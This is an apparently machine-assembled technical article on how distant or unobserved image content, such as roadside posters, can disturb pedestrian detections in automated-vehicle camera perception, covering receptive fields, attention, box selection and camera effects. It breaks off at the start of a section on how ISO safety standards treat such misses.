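# Camera perception in automated driving: protecting detections from distant and unobserved inputs

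## Camera detectors and what it means for a distant input to disturb them

Camera perception is the part of an automated vehicle that turns images into a description of what objects are on the road and where they are. Its core is an object detector, today nearly always a deep neural network, a program whose numerical parameters engineers fit to labelled example images. Each output of the detector, called a *detection*, consists of a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. The software that plans the vehicle's path uses these detections rather than the image itself. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the plan will not account for that person unless an earlier frame or another sensor supplies the missing information.

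The layers of the detector's network combine the pedestrian's pixels with much of the rest of the image, so a change elsewhere in the scene can alter the pedestrian's detection.

In a hypothetical example, a car's forward camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. A pedestrian stands 40 m ahead and appears at the left of the image, enclosed by a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. That box covers 4,000 of about two million pixels, roughly one in 500. A poster hangs beside the road, about 900 pixels to the pedestrian's right. A second image is identical except that the poster shows a different picture. The detector returns a box around the pedestrian in the first image but not in the second, although none of the pedestrian's pixels have changed.

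The scene is invented, but Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Butterfly Effect Attack*. They added noise to the left part of a street photograph from KITTI, a public driving dataset. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, then missed bicycles in the untouched right part. They found the noise by a deliberate search, so the result shows that such failures exist, but not how often an ordinary poster would cause one.

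### From the scene to the brakes

Light from the pedestrian and from the poster passes through the same lens onto an image sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. The elements measure only brightness, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. A readout circuit converts the measurements into numbers, and many automotive sensors merge several exposures to keep detail in both dark and bright areas. An image signal processor then calculates three colour values for every pixel, adjusts tone and noise, and crops or rescales the picture for the software that follows. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in security research) that the finished image is often used to set the sensor's exposure and gain for later frames. One part of the scene can therefore affect how the camera records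 another, even before the software processes the image.

Doan and colleagues describe the detector as a function *f* that maps the finished image, which has *L* × *W* pixels with three colour values each, to a list of *n* predictions. Each prediction (*cl*, *x*, *y*, *l*, *w*) gives a class and the centre, length and width of a box. The class ⊥ means "no object". The pedestrian vanishes from the output when the prediction that covered the pedestrian changes its class to ⊥.

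Real detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and a further step selects among them. The standard method is non-maximum suppression, which Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, set out as a short loop:

1. Discard every box whose confidence lies below a fixed *confidence threshold*.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest confidence.
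3. Delete every other box that overlaps the kept one by more than a second threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain to be processed.

Most convolutional detectors still work this way, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own account of a recent detector. YOLO26 and detectors based on transformers (a network design that relates all parts of the image to one another) can skip this step because they are trained to output one box per object. A confidence threshold is still useful in both designs, but it makes the output change abruptly. With a threshold of 0.25, a pedestrian detection disappears if its score falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When the pedestrian's score is already close to the threshold, a slight influence from the poster is enough to change whether the pedestrian is detected.

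A tracker next links the detections from successive frames into tracks, one for each object. The tracker in *ByteTrack* (2021) first matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then matches low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks, and deletes a track that has been lost for 30 frames. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2026) notes that cameras usually deliver 30 frames a second, so this limit is about one second. A tracker can therefore bridge a short gap in detections, but it can't help if the detector has never picked up the pedestrian.

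In the general pipeline Liu and colleagues describe, a fusion stage combines the objects with the lanes, the open space and the vehicle's own position. A planner uses the result to compute a trajectory, which a control system turns into commands to the vehicle. According to another security review, also titled *SoK* (2026), the weak point is that each module relies on the correctness of the one before it, so a perception error can carry through to the brakes.

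A brief run of missed detections can lead to a collision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after 9 consecutive missed detections, and a physics calculation gives 5 more misses before a collision. At 30 frames per second, those 14 frames last just under half a second. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated run of the driving software Apollo in which a pedestrian went undetected for only a few frames. During those frames, the planner produced a new trajectory that did not account for the pedestrian, and the detection came back too late to prevent the collision.

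The number of frames matters because a poster can remain in view for seconds. If it makes the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame, it may well do so in the next dozen. Random sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so the misses it causes may be scattered enough for a tracker to fill in.

### How detectors are scored

To check whether a detection is right, testers compare its box with a reference box (the "ground truth"), usually drawn by a person. They measure agreement with *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

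If the detector places a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the right of the pedestrian, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. The two boxes together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, the overlap shrinks to 2,000, the combined area grows to 6,000, and the IoU falls to 0.33. Under a common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as correct and the second as a miss. A planner might brake just as well for either, so a detection scored as a miss is not always a hazard on the road.

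A *false negative* is an object that is present but not detected. *Recall* is the share of the objects present that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are correct. If a test set contains 50 pedestrians and the detector finds 45, there are 5 false negatives and recall is 45 / 50 = 0.90. If the detector returned 60 pedestrian boxes in total, precision is 45 / 60 = 0.75. A lower confidence threshold might raise the number of pedestrians found to 48 and the number of boxes to 80, which would give a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.60.

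Precision and recall move in opposite directions as the threshold varies, so researchers summarise them in one number, *average precision* (AP), which averages precision over all levels of recall. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP, although many papers write AP for both. Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe how to calculate AP for COCO, the image collection on which researchers compare most general detectors. The calculation averages precision over 101 levels of recall, ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and 80 classes. AP is useful for comparing detectors across a whole dataset, but it can stay high even when a detector misses particular pedestrians in particular surroundings.

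### What counts as a distant change

A *distant change* is a change to image content more than a stated number of pixels, the *margin*, outside an object's box. A margin is necessary because the box is only approximate and the pixels just outside it may show a pedestrian's shadow or the bag in their hand. Doan and colleagues build a similar buffer into their search, which discourages noise in a band around each box and rewards noise far from the box centres.

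Three other kinds of change can also cost the pedestrian a detection, and discussions of robustness often mix them up with this one.

| Change | Example | The pedestrian's own pixels |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | The pedestrian wears a coat with an unusual pattern | Different |
| Occlusion | A parked van hides the pedestrian's legs | Partly replaced by the van |
| Whole image | Fog settles over the road | Different, like all the others |
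| Distant | A new poster hangs 900 pixels away | Unchanged |

The cases differ in how much information about the pedestrian the image contains. The van hides part of the pedestrian, and no detector can recover what the camera did not record. Fog reduces the contrast of the pedestrian and everything else, but its effects are visible throughout the image, so the vehicle can respond by slowing down. The patterned coat leaves the pedestrian in plain view but gives the detector a new appearance to classify. Changing the poster does not affect how much information the image contains about the pedestrian, so poor visibility cannot explain a miss.

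Standard robustness tests do not isolate this last case. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) notes that two existing benchmarks, one using corruptions such as noise, blur and weather and the other using changes of style such as paintings and sketches, alter the object together with its background, so one cannot tell from a drop in the score which change caused it.

A change is distant if the two images, compared as they enter the detector, are identical inside the pedestrian's box plus the margin and differ elsewhere. The place of comparison matters because the camera's exposure control can change the pedestrian's pixels too. Suppose the poster is a bright digital panel that lights up at dusk. The camera may shorten its exposure in response, which makes the pedestrian darker. Although the panel is 900 pixels away, for the detector this is a change to the whole image.

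*Interference* is the loss or corruption of an object's detection caused by a distant change that leaves the object equally visible. The definition says "equally visible" rather than "identical" because no two frames from a real road agree in every pixel, so a road test can only require that the pedestrian be as easy to make out as before. Doan and colleagues observed five effects of their noise. It changed the size of boxes and made detected objects disappear, which are both interference. It also created ghost objects, removed existing ghosts, and sometimes made the detector find an object it had previously missed. A ghost can cause needless braking, but it is not interference because the detector has not failed to detect a real object.

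### Why detectors use the surroundings

Detectors use image content outside an object, called *context*, as evidence about the object, and it usually helps. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 240 papers, gives the example of a keyboard in a blurred photograph, which is hard to recognise alone but easy to recognise in front of a monitor and beside a mouse. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) lists small objects, partly hidden objects and poor image quality as the conditions in which context matters most, and a pedestrian at 40 m can meet all of them. In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) measured the benefit by blacking out everything around the objects in COCO photographs and then uncovering it in steps. Accuracy peaked with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side, at 90.2%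 for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLOv3, and declined as more of the background was uncovered. They suspect that the link between an object and its surroundings is closest at about that range. The 100-pixel figure does not apply directly to a 1,920-pixel frame, because COCO photographs are much smaller, but the result suggests that most of the useful context lies fairly near the object and that a poster 900 pixels away provides little evidence about a pedestrian.

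### Unobserved inputs

An *unobserved input* is an input, or a combination of object and surroundings, that is absent from the training and test data. A new poster is unobserved in this sense even if it is sharp in the camera image. A familiar poster can also be part of an unobserved combination. The training data may contain thousands of pedestrians and the same poster, but no image with the two together in this arrangement.

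A small experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert isolates the effect of putting a familiar object in a new combination with other familiar objects. They built images in four quarters, with a pullover or a shirt at the top left and other items of clothing in the remaining three, and trained small networks to tell the pullover from the shirt. With the other quarters black, a network that used the full image was right 86.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when the pullover and the shirt each always appeared with their own set of other items, in both training and testing. Swapping the two sets only in the test images reduced accuracy to 0%, although the network had been trained on every type of clothing shown and only the pairing was new. Real scenes never tie an object to its surroundings so rigidly, so the size of this drop should not be extrapolated to road traffic.

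If distant parts of an image can affect a pedestrian's detection, there are too many possible combinations to observe them all in testing. A test set would have to cover each pedestrian in every possible setting. Suppose that 1,000 images represent the appearance of pedestrians well enough, and that 20 features of the distant scene, such as a poster, a parked bus or a low sun, can each be present or absent. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, settings and about a billion combinations. At 30 frames a second, recording each combination once would take about 13 months. The real number of combinations is larger, because a poster can show many different pictures.

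Zlotnikov and colleagues faced the same growth in their benchmark. They pair 80 object classes with 365 scene categories, which gives 29,200 pairs even before anything varies within a category, and they generate the natural backgrounds during the test because storing every combination would be impractical. If the detection depended only on the box and its margin, the tests would have to cover only the 1,000 pedestrians in the example and what stands close to them, not the million distant surroundings.

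## How distant parts of the image reach a detection

A poster 900 pixels from a pedestrian can affect the pedestrian's detection only if some computation combines information from both places. In an automated vehicle, the camera performs some of these computations before the detector receives the image. Others take place in the detector's network, one selects among the detector's boxes, and others merge successive frames or images from several cameras. For safety, the most important difference between them is how far they carry influence. Some cannot carry influence beyond a certain distance. In others, influence fades with distance but never reaches zero, and in some, distance makes no difference.

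### Convolution

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers called a *feature map*. Each position on the grid, called a *unit*, takes a weighted sum of a small window of the layer below, typically 3 × 3 positions, and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The width of the window is the *kernel size*, *k*. The *stride*, *s*, is the number of positions the window moves from one unit to the next, so a stride of 2 halves the width and height of the map.

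A unit in the second layer depends on nine units in the first, and each of those depends on its own window of the image. The area of the image that a unit depends on therefore grows with every layer. This area is the unit's *theoretical receptive field*, and a pixel outside it cannot change the unit's value.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the field with a recursion. It starts from a single unit in the last layer, *L*, where the width is *r*<sub>L</sub> = 1, and works down to the image, which is layer 0:

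*r*<sub>l−1</sub> = *s*<sub>l</sub> · *r*<sub>l</sub> + (*k*<sub>l</sub> − *s*<sub>l</sub>)

For a stack of four layers with 3 × 3 kernels and strides of 2, 1, 2 and 1, the calculation runs from the top down:

1. Layer 4, stride 1: 1 × 1 + (3 − 1) = 3
2. Layer 3, stride 2: 2 × 3 + (3 − 2) = 7
3. Layer 2, stride 1: 1 × 7 + (3 − 1) = 9
4. Layer 1, stride 2: 2 × 9 + (3 − 2) = 19

Each unit at the top of this stack depends on 19 × 19 pixels. If every stride were 1, the field would be 9 pixels wide. A stride multiplies the contribution of every later layer, which is why units in deep networks have such wide fields. Araujo and his co-authors calculated the fields of well-known image networks, including several that detectors use to extract features. The last two columns below apply their figures to the pedestrian and the poster.

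| Network | Width of theoretical field (pixels) | Reach to each side (pixels) | Poster 900 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 105 | Outside |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 241 | Outside |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 513 | Outside |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | 753 | Outside |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 3,039 | 1,519 | Inside |

These figures are for the feature extractor alone, and the layers that a detector adds extend them. Input size also matters. If the software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the poster is only 300 pixels from the pedestrian, which is within the reach of ResNet-101. Convolution's reach has a hard limit that depends on the complete detector and its input size, and engineers can calculate it from the design without running tests.

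Pixels inside the field differ greatly in their influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* with the partial derivative ∂*y*/∂*x*, which is how much a unit's output *y* changes for a small change in a pixel *x*. They showed that the influence often follows a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that peaks at the centre of the field. It peaks there because central pixels have many more paths through the layers to the unit than pixels near the edge.

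Counting paths through the simplest network they analyse shows this. The network is one-dimensional, and each unit adds up two neighbouring units of the layer below. After ten layers the field is 11 pixels wide, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths lead from those pixels to the output. Of these paths, 252 start at the middle pixel and only one starts at each end pixel. The middle five pixels account for 912 paths, or 89%.

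For *n* layers of *k* × *k* kernels with equal weights and a stride of 1, the standard deviation of the curve is √(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12). With 3 × 3 kernels, it rises from 4.1 pixels at 25 layers to 8.2 pixels at 100 layers, while the theoretical field grows from 51 to 201 pixels. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore doubles the width of the curve but nearly quadruples the theoretical field, so the influential part becomes a smaller share of that field.

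Trained networks show the same gap. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label the pixels of street scenes from CamVid, a driving dataset. The network's theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its *effective receptive field*, the region with more than negligible influence, was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the theoretical field.

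This protection is weaker than it may seem, because small influences can add up. Suppose each of the 4,000 pixels in the pedestrian's box has an influence of 1, and each pixel of a 300 × 200 poster has an influence of 0.01. If all 60,000 poster pixels push the output in the same direction, their combined influence is 600, or 15% of the pedestrian's. The measurements by Luo and colleagues are also averages of responses to very small changes, so they describe typical behaviour and do not bound the effect of one large change.

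Newer networks may not keep the bell shape. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared ResNet-101 with SLaK and UniRepLKNet, two networks with much larger kernels. The larger kernels widened the effective field, but influence no longer declined smoothly from the centre. It peaked in unexpected places or stayed similar over a range of distances. Their own network combines kernels of 7, 9 and 11 positions to widen the field while keeping most of the influence near the centre. Designers can therefore choose a network in which influence fades with distance, but they cannot assume that every network has this property.

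### Dilation, pooling and normalisation

*Dilated convolution* spaces out the positions in the kernel's window, so that the same nine weights span a larger area. With a dilation factor α, a kernel of size *k* spans α(*k* − 1) + 1 positions, and the recursion uses this span in place of *k*. Four 3 × 3 layers with a stride of 1 have a field 9 pixels wide, which dilation factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 increase to 31 pixels. Pixels outside this larger field still cannot affect the output. Luo and colleagues found that dilation also enlarges the effective field.

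*Global pooling* removes the limit altogether. It reduces a feature map to one number, the average or maximum over the whole image, which the network can then combine with the features at every position. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) describes how networks that assign a class to every pixel use pooling to add context. ParseNet pools its final features over the whole image, and PSPNet pools them at several scales. The added context improves accuracy, but in the paper's attack experiments, changes that disturbed networks that use context barely affected a plain convolutional network.

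Unlike a maximum, an average dilutes a distant change. At a total stride of 32, a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels gives a feature map of about 60 × 34 = 2,040 positions. Suppose that one feature is 0 everywhere until a new poster raises it to 10 at 20 positions. The average rises by about 0.1 and the maximum by 10, and every position, including the pedestrian's, receives the new value. The poster's distance from the pedestrian affects neither value, though its size affects the average.

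Normalisation can open a similar route, depending on which data it uses. It rescales a feature *x* to (*x* − μ)/σ, where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes μ and σ from the current data only during training. In use they are constants, so, as Araujo and colleagues point out, the step adds nothing to the receptive field. Layer normalisation in a typical vision transformer uses only the features at a single position, so it adds no spatial reach either.

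Instance and group normalisation use a mean and standard deviation computed from the current image, even when the detector is in use. Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the image, and a value of 3 at the pedestrian. If a bright sign then raises the feature to 20 at 1% of the positions, all far from the pedestrian, the mean becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation about 2.2. The pedestrian's normalised value falls from 3 to about 1.3. The sign changes this value through the shared mean and standard deviation, even though no path of convolutions connects it to the pedestrian.

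### Attention

Transformers divide the image, or a feature map computed from it, into *tokens*, each a list of numbers that describes one patch. An attention layer lets every token draw information from the others. It computes three vectors from each token, called the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*, and combines them as follows:

output<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>, where *w*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*s*<sub>im</sub>) and *s*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*

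The score *s*<sub>ij</sub> measures how well the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens and one query belongs to the pedestrian. For that query, each of the 20 tokens on the pedestrian scores 4, and each of the other 980 scores 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the pedestrian's tokens contribute 20 × 54.6 = 1,092 to the sum and the rest contribute 980. The pedestrian's tokens therefore get 1,092 / 2,072, or about 53%, of the weight. The next table shows what happens when the score of one distant token rises and nothing else changes.

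| Score of the distant token | Its share of the weight | The pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 4 | 3% | 51% |
| 6 | 16% | 44% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% |

One token among a thousand outweighs the pedestrian if its score is 8, because each additional point multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7. The formula does not include distance. Networks usually add information about position to the tokens and may learn to give nearby ones higher scores, but nothing in full attention prevents a distant token from getting a high score.

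The effect is weaker in a real network because it runs several attention operations in parallel, and a typical layer adds their result to the token's existing features instead of replacing them. A fall from 53% to 22% in one operation reduces the evidence that operation passes on, but it does not remove information about the pedestrian from the network.

The example also shows how a measurement based on small changes can mislead. At a score of 0, raising the distant token's score reduces the pedestrian's weight by about 0.025 percentage points per point. Extending that rate to eight points predicts a loss of 0.2 percentage points, but the actual loss is 31. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found a related effect in trained transformers. In most cases they measured, the gradient through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through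 the values. A gradient-based measurement therefore treats the weights as nearly constant, even where a large change could shift them.

Lovisotto and colleagues also explain how one token can attract attention weight from many queries at once. A layer's queries and keys can form two well-separated clusters. If one token's key moves towards the queries, its score rises for all of them. Training can strengthen this effect by producing large weights that amplify small differences between tokens. In the encoder of DETR, the first widely known transformer detector, the largest amplification factor in each of six layers was between 1.2 and 1.3 before training and between 8 and 50 afterwards. The researchers studied deliberate manipulation of this weakness, so their work does not show that ordinary posters produce such keys.

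Some transformers limit which tokens have access to one another. *Cross-DINO* (2025), a study of small-object detection, mapped the effective receptive field of the central pixel in several networks. DeiT-S, which uses full attention, had a global field. Swin-T, which confines attention to windows, had a local one, like the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. VMamba-T had a global field without using attention, because it scans across the image and carries information along.

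Many detectors also restrict attention to save computing time. *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026) describes Deformable DETR as taking only a few samples around a reference point. This reduces how many distant places can contribute to a detection, but it doesn't set a fixed radius around the pedestrian, because the network computes where the samples lie. An engineer has to check the attention pattern in every layer before claiming that a transformer has a hard distance limit.

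### Selecting the boxes

Even if the network gave the pedestrian's box the same score in both images, the detector could still discard that box during non-maximum suppression. This step compares boxes with each other, so whether the detector keeps one can depend on another.

Suppose four boxes of the same class, A, B, C and D, stand in a row with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each overlaps its immediate neighbours enough to trigger deletion. Suppression keeps A and deletes B, then keeps C and deletes D. Now suppose a new box, N, appears with a score of 0.95 and overlaps only A. Suppression keeps N and deletes A. With A gone, it keeps B and deletes C, then keeps D. N has changed the result for all four original boxes. If C was the only box around a pedestrian, that person is now missing from the output.

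In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) proposed such chain reactions as a partial explanation for why pasting objects into photographs changed detections elsewhere. They didn't test this explanation, and they thought it more likely that the network mixes features from different objects. One of their examples directly supports feature mixing. YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. It returned "cat" when they blacked out everything except the cat, and "dog" when they then added random noise outside the cat's bounding box.

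The number of links a chain needs to cross the image depends on the width of its boxes. Two boxes of equal size and width *w*, shifted sideways by *x*, have an IoU of (*w* − *x*)/(*w* + *x*), so an IoU above 0.5 requires a shift of less than a third of the width. Pedestrian boxes 40 pixels wide can therefore move the effect by about 13 pixels per link, and crossing 900 pixels would take at least 68 links with suitably ordered scores. Car boxes 300 pixels wide would need about nine. Many detectors also apply suppression to each class separately, which breaks the chain wherever the class changes. The effect doesn't weaken along the chain but stops at the first gap, so it is plausible in a dense crowd or a row of parked cars and very unlikely across an open street.

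A cap on the number of boxes can let an object anywhere in the image remove a detection. Suppose a detector keeps its 300 highest-scoring candidates and a pedestrian's box ranks 290th. If a poster full of faces elsewhere in the image adds 15 candidates with higher scores, the pedestrian's box falls to 305th and the detector discards it. This matters mainly for faint or partly hidden pedestrians, since a box with a high score is far from the cut-off. A cap before the final stage can have the same effect, and the lost box then never appears in the list that the detector saves.

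Detectors of the DETR family, which usually skip non-maximum suppression, start from a fixed set of *object queries*, commonly 300 or 900, each yielding one candidate detection. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes how the queries compete by attending to one another and come to specialise in different objects. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Order Matters* that this attention, together with training that matches each real object to a single query, does much the same job as suppression. They add that with hundreds of queries, the attention may not concentrate well on close competitors, the only ones that matter for removing duplicates.

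In principle, every query can influence every other, no matter how far apart they are in the image. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MDS-DETR* while designing a learned replacement for suppression. They let each query attend only to queries with higher confidence, so that a duplicate can be suppressed in favour of the better box. They were concerned that a correct query with no higher-confidence duplicate might instead attend to unrelated objects, which would distort its prediction. They therefore added an extra token to absorb the unwanted attention and a term that depends on the relative position of the boxes. Both measures can weaken a distant object's influence, but neither sets it to zero. If a distant billboard produces a query with higher confidence than the pedestrian's, the pedestrian's query can still attend to it.

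### Earlier frames and other cameras

The routes described so far operate within one image. Many current driving systems combine the views of several cameras on a *bird's-eye-view* grid, a map of the ground around the car in which each cell holds features. They also keep features from earlier frames, correct them for the car's movement and merge them with the new ones. This helps the system follow a pedestrian who passes behind a van, but it also means that a poster can affect a detection after the poster is out of view.

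How long the effect lasts depends on the type of memory. In a simple recurrent memory, the state after each frame might be 80% of the old state plus 20% of the new features. If a poster stays in view for 30 frames, almost the entire state comes from frames that contain it. Ten frames after the poster has gone, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the state still comes from those frames, and after 30 frames about 0.1% does, but the share never reaches zero. If a memory stores only the raw features of the last four frames, the effect ends after four frames. That limit disappears if the stored features already include information from earlier frames, because each frame then passes some of that information to the next. Networks that learn what to keep have no fixed rate of decay, so some content may last much longer than average.

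Memory can also protect the detection of a pedestrian. If the detector found the person before the poster came into view, the stored features can support the detection while the poster disturbs the new ones. The result therefore depends on the order of events, which a test on single images cannot reproduce.

Merging several cameras lets a detection depend on a wider area of the scene. A typical design computes each cell of the grid from the cameras that can see that part of the ground, so a side camera does not contribute directly to a cell that only the front camera sees. Later layers then combine neighbouring cells by convolution or attention. With convolution, the same recursion gives the receptive field on the grid, which can be converted to metres. If each cell is 0.5 m wide and the later layers have a receptive field 41 cells wide, a detection depends on features up to 10 m away in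 each direction. Each of those features also has a receptive field in the camera images, so the part of the scene that can affect the detection depends on both fields. With full attention across the grid, anything one camera sees can affect a detection in front of another.

The pixel margin that defines a distant change does not apply directly across cameras. If a poster appears only in the left camera's image and the pedestrian only in the front camera's, the distance between them cannot be measured in pixels. An engineer could treat every change in the other image as distant, unless the views overlap and the pedestrian appears in both.

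End-to-end driving networks train perception and planning together, and many pass internal features to the planner alongside or instead of a list of boxes. The poster could therefore alter the planned path without changing the pedestrian's box, class or score. A requirement that applies only to detections would not cover such a change.

### The camera

A bright panel or a low sun can also affect a detection through the camera, by changing the whole image. A test that edits stored images does not capture this effect.

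Automatic exposure is the clearest example. Suppose the camera keeps the average brightness of the frame at 100, and the pedestrian measures 60 against a wall at 80. A digital panel covering 5% of the frame lights up, rising from 100 to 1,100. This would raise the average to 150, so the camera cuts the exposure by a third. The pedestrian falls to 40 and the wall to 53. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 20 to 13, so sensor noise can hide it more easily. With this simple form of metering, the panel has the same effect wherever it is in the frame. Many cameras give some zones more weight than others, but a zone with a small weight still affects the exposure. The correction usually takes effect a few frames later.

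With flare, by contrast, light from a strong source scatters inside the lens and spreads a veil over the image. If the veil adds 40 to both the pedestrian and the wall, their values rise from 60 and 80 to 100 and 120. The difference is still 20, but the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.20. The veil generally weakens gradually with distance from the source. Reflections between the lens surfaces can also produce bright spots on the opposite side of the image.

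Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness that the sensor records into the smaller range of the finished image. If the camera uses the whole frame to set a single tone curve, a bright panel can change the pedestrian's pixel values however far apart the two are in the image. Local tone mapping adjusts each area according to its surroundings, so the distance over which one part of the image can affect another depends on how large those surroundings are.

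Video compression at a fixed data rate can let one part of an image affect how a distant part is stored. The encoder has to divide a limited amount of data over the whole frame, so when a detailed or flickering panel uses more of it, the encoder may store a pedestrian elsewhere in the frame more coarsely. A still-image format such as JPEG divides the picture into small blocks, and at a fixed quality setting a poster cannot alter the pixels of a distant block. Systems that pass uncompressed images from the camera to the detector avoid this effect, but their engineers may still train and test the detector on compressed recordings.

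### From a possible route to a measured failure

A detection can depend on a distant part of the image if there is a route between them. This dependence causes a pedestrian to be missed only if it lowers the pedestrian's score, is strong enough, and changes the final output. The further the score lies above the confidence threshold, the stronger the dependence must be.

Training tends to keep most of these effects small. If posters vary freely in the training images while the pedestrians' labels stay the same, a network that reacts to posters makes more errors, and training adjusts its weights to reduce them. Familiar posters may therefore never produce the distant token with a score of 8. This reasoning is weaker for an unobserved poster, because no training example has tested the network's response to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether that response is harmful.

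If a hard limit on the detector's reach means that no computation connects the poster to the pedestrian, the poster cannot cause a miss, whatever picture it shows. This holds only if the limit blocks every route between them. A convolutional detector with a reach of 241 pixels loses its limit if a designer adds one global pooling layer, and a cap on the number of boxes can undo the limit without any change to the network. Designers also have a reason to prefer a long reach, because the networks with larger receptive fields that Araujo and colleagues compared tended to classify images more accurately, although with diminishing returns.

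Engineers cannot tell from the output alone which route caused a miss, but they can narrow it down by recording intermediate results for both images. If the pedestrian's candidate box keeps its score until selection and then disappears, the selection step is responsible. If the score has already fallen, the cause is in the network, and replacing the current normalisation statistics or attention weights with those from the first image can help locate it. For a system with memory, engineers can repeat the test with the memory cleared.

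## What the road-vehicle safety standards ask of perception

A detector can miss a pedestrian because of a new poster even when the camera and processor work and the network computes what its trained parameters specify. Automotive safety standards first addressed failures of parts, and only later documents treat this kind of miss as a safety problem.

### Which document covers what

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), it covers faults, which can be systematic, like a programming error, or random, like a failing memory cell. For systems with complex sensors such as cameras, ISO 21448 adds *functional insufficiencies*, which are limitations of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing has broken. Engineers call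 this field "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in road vehicles and complements the other two standards.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system. It builds on the three documents above and mainly concerns Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 it needs no such person within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for.

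*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) adds several documents on AI in general and on security. The table applies the main ones to the pedestrian and the poster.

| Document | Subject | Question in the pedestrian scene |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Can a memory fault corrupt the pedestrian's box? |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Can a poster make an intact detector miss the pedestrian? |
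| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI systems and models in vehicles | Which properties must the network have, and what data and tests support them? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole automated driving system | Does the car avoid the pedestrian, using all its sensors? |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Risk management for AI systems | Which general AI properties matter for the camera? |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | How can engineers assess the detector's robustness? |
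| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Could somebody design the poster to hide the pedestrian? |

ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to different parts of the detector. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained network and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 covers processing steps that are not AI models. A poster that draws attention weight away from the pedestrian therefore affects the part under ISO/PAS 8800, while one that adds a box and changes the outcome of non-maximum suppression acts through ordinary code. Neither the network nor the code is faulty, so both misses belong in the ISO 21448 analysis. Engineers can avoid a gap between the documents by placing the requirement on the complete detector, from the finished image to the final list of detections.

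### How ISO 21448 treats the poster

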